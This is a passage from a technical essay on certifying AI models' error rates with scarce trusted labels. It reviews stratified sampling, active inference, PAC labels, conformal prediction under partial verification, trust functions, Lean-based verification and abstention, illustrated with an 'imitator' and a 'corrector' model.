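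Stratifying also makes an exact certificate possible for the hard inputs. Suppose the chemist labels 200 inputs from each group, and the corrector makes 2 errors on the easy ones and 10 on the hard ones. With half of δ = 0.05 assigned to each group, the binomial bounds are 3.6 and 9.0 percent, and their weighted average is 4.7 percent. The corrector meets a 5 percent target overall, and the user also has a bound for the hard inputs. A random sample of 400 with 7 errors would give a tighter overall bound of 3.3 percent but contain only about 80 hard inputs. For the imitator, the stratified bound is typically about 12 percent.

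If the user guesses poorly about which inputs are hard, they waste labels, but the guarantee still holds as long as the chemist labels a random sample within each group.

### Letting a model choose the cases

Instead of defining groups by hand, the user can let a model's uncertainty determine each case's chance of a label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, call this active inference. They start from predictions f(X) of the quantity they want to average and correct them with labels Y from the chosen cases:

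$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right).$$

If every case has the same chance of getting a trusted label, the method is prediction-powered inference. The best chances are proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, so the method labels most often where f is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès describe this as stratifying the population by the model's certainty.

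"Active Statistical Inference" tested the method on three datasets with known answers, using 90 percent confidence intervals. Active inference matched the interval width of prediction-powered inference with random sampling while using about 25 percent fewer labels for approval ratings in an election survey, over 60 percent fewer for the relation between age and income in census data, and 20 to 25 percent fewer for a question about protein structure. Its main guarantee is asymptotic, so it is weaker than a binomial certificate.

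To measure selective risk this way, Y is whether the model's answer is wrong. If f is the weak supervisor's mark, the best chance of giving an input a trusted label depends on how often the supervisor is wrong on that kind of input. In the two-region example, the supervisor is wrong on 1 percent of easy inputs and 40 percent of hard ones, so each hard input is about six times as likely to get a trusted label. With unlimited weak labels, the variance per trusted label is 0.043 for both models. A random sample without weak labels gives 0.077 for the imitator and 0.018 for the corrector, so the variance is well below the random sample's for the imitator but 2.4 times as large for the corrector. An estimate of the model's error rate in each region is a better choice for f and would reduce the variance to that of the best split in the table.

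The user also has to decide whose uncertainty should guide the selection. Sending the chemist the answers on which the model and supervisor disagree would catch less than a tenth of the imitator's errors. The imitator's own confidence could be an even worse guide if it mainly predicts agreement with the supervisor. If a misleading score sends only 5 percent of the labels to hard inputs instead of 20 percent, the variance for the imitator is two and a half times that of a random sample.

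Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing model-guided selection with random sampling. If each contributes half of a case's chance of being labeled, every case keeps at least half the chance it would have under random sampling, so the variance is at most twice that of a random sample. In the earlier example, hard inputs would get 12.5 percent of the labels, and the variance would be only 7 percent higher than with a random sample.

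Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture of random and active sampling from an estimate of how large the prediction errors are. They prove that in large samples this does no worse than either strategy alone, if their estimate of the best mixture is consistent. In a test on the election survey with a poorly trained model, active sampling did worse than random sampling and the mixture did better than both. In case the error estimates are wrong, they also offer a version that picks the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance within a set range. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smooth labelling rule that minimises the variance. Estimating where predictions fail requires some trusted labels from the hard cases,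 so these methods improve on a first random sample but still need one.

### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

Sometimes the user wants a correctly labelled dataset more than an estimate of the model's error rate. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) keep a model's labels where the model is certain and buy expert labels for the rest.

1. Draw a random pilot sample, get expert labels for it, and weight them by the inverse of their sampling chances if these differ.
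2. For each uncertainty level u, compute an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that is both mislabelled by the model and at or below u.
3. Find the lowest level at which this bound exceeds the target.
4. Get expert labels for every case at or above that level, and keep the model's labels for the others.

The share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most the target with a chosen probability, however poor the uncertainty scores are. The user doesn't have to correct for trying many levels, because the share in step 2 can only grow as u rises. The table gives results for a 5 percent target and a 5 percent chance of failure. GPT-4o labelled the texts and an image classifier labelled ImageNet.

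| Task | Model's error rate without experts | Expert labels saved, on average | Error that 95% of runs stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving on political bias to 42 percent.

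These error rates are averaged over the model's and the experts' labels. The method treats expert labels as correct, so all the errors are among the model's labels. For political bias, the model labelled only a small part of the data, and in an unlucky run a fifth or more of those labels could be wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore call this a guarantee for the dataset, whereas their own method limits errors among the machine-made labels.

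Labels on the hard inputs can also stay inaccurate. Suppose the imitator is more certain on every easy input than on any hard one, and its certainty carries no other information. With a 5 percent target and plenty of pilot labels, the experts would label only about 9 percent of the dataset, all of it hard. The imitator would label the remaining hard inputs and get 38 percent of them wrong, so 21 percent of all hard inputs would be mislabeled.

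The method also assumes that experts can label the cases the model is uncertain about. If those cases are hard for experts too, their labels may be weak, and the method saves expert labels on the cases that least needed them.

### Leaving hard searches unfinished

In one setting, the user can leave hard cases unresolved without weakening the guarantee. A model writes many candidate solutions to a problem and ranks them, and the user wants to return enough of the top-ranked ones to include an acceptable solution with a stated probability. The nonconformity score of a calibration problem is the rank of its first acceptable solution. Scoring a hard problem can take hundreds of checks.

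In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the threshold is a single value in the sorted list of scores, so it doesn't matter how far above the threshold a problem's score is. Their method checks the top-ranked candidate of every problem, then the second-ranked candidate of every problem still without an acceptable one, and so on. It stops when the remaining checks can't change the threshold.

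The paper's example has five problems, and the threshold is the fourth-smallest score. Four problems have their first acceptable candidate at ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the fifth would need ten checks. The method finds the threshold of 2 after nine checks instead of seventeen, without finishing the fifth search. Its prediction sets are always identical to those from complete checking. When the threshold is finite and the coverage target is high enough, the method uses fewer than twice the minimum number of checks that could establish the threshold.

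Yu, Gu and colleagues compared this with working through the problems one at a time and stopping as soon as the threshold was certain. For 300 maths problems, an 80 percent target and candidates from a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of checks fell by 82 percent, from 8,385 to 1,523. Across their main tests, the saving ranged from 15 to 82 percent and was smaller for stricter targets, because the threshold then lies deeper in the lists. With a 90 percent target and a 1-billion-parameter model, the saving was 12 percent, and the predictor had to return every candidate in 43 percent of the random splits.

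This doesn't let the user leave hard problems out of the calibration set. Someone still has to correctly reject the top candidates for those problems, and Yu, Gu and colleagues treat every verdict as true. If a weak checker accepts a convincing wrong solution to a hard problem, that problem gets a low score, which can make the threshold too low.

### Predicting where the supervisor is reliable

Predicting which weak labels are correct could show the user where trusted labels are most needed. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to do this from the weak teacher's internal activations at the last token of its answer. The paper trains the network on a benchmark with known answers, then applies it to other benchmarks with the same format.

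On multiple-choice questions, 98 percent of the weak labels that the network rated most likely to be correct were correct. For a network trained on MATH and applied to the harder problems of Omni-MATH, the figure was only 69 percent. The network's predictions got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. In chess, it selected easier puzzles than random or confidence-based selection did.

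The predictor therefore needs its own trusted labels, which usually come from tasks where they are plentiful. Its scores may be least reliable on the hard cases, where the user has no labels to check them. Setting the threshold in *Trust Functions* also requires trusted labels from the new task. The paper's bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For a 10 percent target and δ = 0.05, it requires at least 150 error-free labels, compared with 29 for the exact binomial bound. The main procedure doesn't correct for trying several thresholds.

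It is safer to use trust scores to set each case's chance of getting a trusted label than to decide which cases don't need one. If the chemist never checks labels with high scores, overlap fails for those cases, and wrong labels with high scores will stay hidden.

### When the expert can't judge some of the sampled cases

The user controls which cases go to the chemist, but not which ones the chemist can judge. Suppose the user draws a random sample, and the chemist can judge every easy question but only 30 percent of the hard ones. If the user discards the unjudged questions, the imitator's measured error rate is 3.6 percent. Giving the judged hard questions more weight brings the estimate back to 8.4 percent, but only if the imitator is wrong as often on the hard questions the chemist can judge as on those they can't.

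This is doubtful, because what makes a question hard for the chemist may also make it hard for the model. If the imitator is wrong on 20 percent of the hard questions the chemist can judge, it must be wrong on 46 percent of the hard questions the chemist can't judge. The weighted estimate is then 4.8 percent, so with enough labels the imitator would pass a 5 percent target.

Privileged conformal prediction tries to account for such differences with information recorded only for the calibration examples, such as the annotator's level of expertise or the time they spent on a question. In the notation of Feldman and colleagues, Z is this information and M is 0 if the label is clean and 1 if it is corrupted or missing. The method calibrates on the clean labels, with weights

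$$w(z) = \frac{P(M=0)}{P(M=0 \mid Z=z)}.$$

If Z shows only whether a question is easy or hard, the weights in the chemist's case are 0.86 and 2.87. The method assumes that among examples with the same Z, corruption is independent of the input and the true label. For the chemist, Z would have to capture everything about a question that affects both whether they can judge it and whether the model gets it right. The user also has to know which labels are clean, which is easy when M records a missing trusted label but not when a weak supervisor makes unmarked mistakes. If some value of Z never occurs with a clean label, its weight is infinite, so overlap is still necessary.

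Feldman and colleagues show that the method can remain valid even when the estimated weights are quite inaccurate. For cases where it doesn't, they propose uncertain imputation, which uses Z to predict the missing labels. For example, a detailed clinical report may reveal a diagnosis that the image alone does not. Uncertain imputation preserves the uncertainty about each label, because treating a single best guess as certain could make the prediction sets too small.

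In a test on medical survey data, Feldman and colleagues removed labels at random with probabilities that depended on people's characteristics. Calibrating only on the remaining labels gave coverage below the 90 percent target, and so did privileged conformal prediction with estimated weights. Uncertain imputation met the target. They also combine both methods with ordinary conformal prediction, and the combined procedure is valid if the assumptions of any one of the three hold. It has no guarantee if the assumptions of all three fail, which could happen if a chemist skips questions for reasons that nobody recorded.

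A cautious alternative is to count every unjudged answer as wrong. This requires no assumption about the chemist, but with 14 percent of the sample unjudged, the bound cannot fall below 14 percent.

### Formal proofs, outcomes and panels

A computer can sometimes check an answer that no person can judge directly. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A language model can translate a problem and a proposed answer into a Lean statement, and if a program then finds a proof that Lean accepts, the statement is true. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this helps to select correct answers.

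Bourigault and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions to each of 378 maths problems, grouped the equivalent answers, and tried to prove the four most common answers to each problem. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter translator, Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for only 28 percent of the problems. A proof attempt can fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the translation is faulty, Lean's library lacks a fact, or the search runs out of time. They therefore treat unproved answers as unresolved. Counting them as wrong would give any method of choosing answers an error rate of at least 72 percent, even though taking the most common answer was right about 91 percent of the time.

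A successful proof is not always good evidence either. For a problem whose answer was 129, one translation stated only that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but leaves out the problem. Bourigault and colleagues estimate, from one annotator's audit of 45 examples, that about 43 percent of the proved statements faithfully represented their problem. A user who took every proof as a trusted label would accept some wrong answers as right, and these would act as shared errors in the calibration set.

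The CovCal method accepts a proved answer only if proofs cover enough of the 32 solutions and the answer is sufficiently more common than any unproved alternative. The most common proved answer was right 96 percent of the time when proved answers accounted for at least three-quarters of the solutions, and 20 percent of the time when they accounted for less than a quarter. Lean supplies the score that decides which problems to answer, but the trusted labels in this experiment still come from an answer key, because the calibration step compares the accepted answers with the benchmark's known answers.

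With a 15 percent target and δ = 0.05, CovCal's ability to issue a certificate depended on the translator. After correcting for its search over 125 combinations of thresholds, the method needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error. The general-purpose translator led to only about 32 accepted answers among 151 calibration problems, so none of 20 random splits produced a certificate. Choosing the thresholds on separate data lowers the minimum to 19, and 12 of the splits then produced a certificate. A translator specialised in theorem proving raised the share of problems with a proof to 79 percent. Using this translator, 17 of the 20 splits produced a certificate even with the full correction, and the method answered about 48 percent of the problems with 98 percent accuracy.

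The certificate doesn't cover the other half of the problems. It doesn't apply to answers that a system gives by majority vote when the proof evidence is too thin, or to the 122 of the original 500 problems that the researchers excluded, such as those that ask for a proof or depend on a diagram. Bourigault and colleagues also use a two-worlds argument to prove that Lean's output alone can't certify the chosen answer while an unproved rival answer remains.

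Outcomes can provide trusted labels in other fields. A chemist who can't tell whether a proposed synthesis will work can run it in the laboratory. But if the laboratory runs only the proposals that look promising, the others have no chance of being labeled, so there is no overlap for them. The laboratory would need to run a random share of those too. If outcomes take years, the company may have replaced the model that made the predictions by the time it can evaluate them. Measurements also have errors. According to Candès and colleagues, two experimental structures of the same protein typically differ by a mean squared deviation of about 0.36, so no check against a single experiment can be more exact than that.

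A panel of experts can correct individual slips, especially if the members judge each case separately before discussing it. But their agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, just as it doesn't for a panel of weak supervisors. Even a standard answer key can be wrong. *Trust Functions* used a chess engine to examine moves that its network trusted but the dataset marked as wrong, and found that many were stronger than the official solution.

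### Abstaining where nobody can judge

If the company has no way to get trusted labels for the hard questions, it can have the model abstain on them. The labels from easy questions then support a valid certificate for the questions the model still answers, as long as the system can recognise the hard ones. If the system misses a tenth of the hard questions and the model answers them, the imitator's risk among its answers is 1.9 percent, above the 1.5 percent bound.

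The trusted labels don't show what the company gives up by abstaining. The imitator and the corrector are both wrong on 1 percent of easy inputs, so the chemist's labels can't be used to distinguish them. On hard inputs, the answers withheld by abstaining would be wrong 38 percent of the time if the model is the imitator and 5 percent of the time if it is the corrector. The company may still prefer to abstain because a wrong answer would be costly, but it has to decide without an estimate of how often the withheld answers are wrong.
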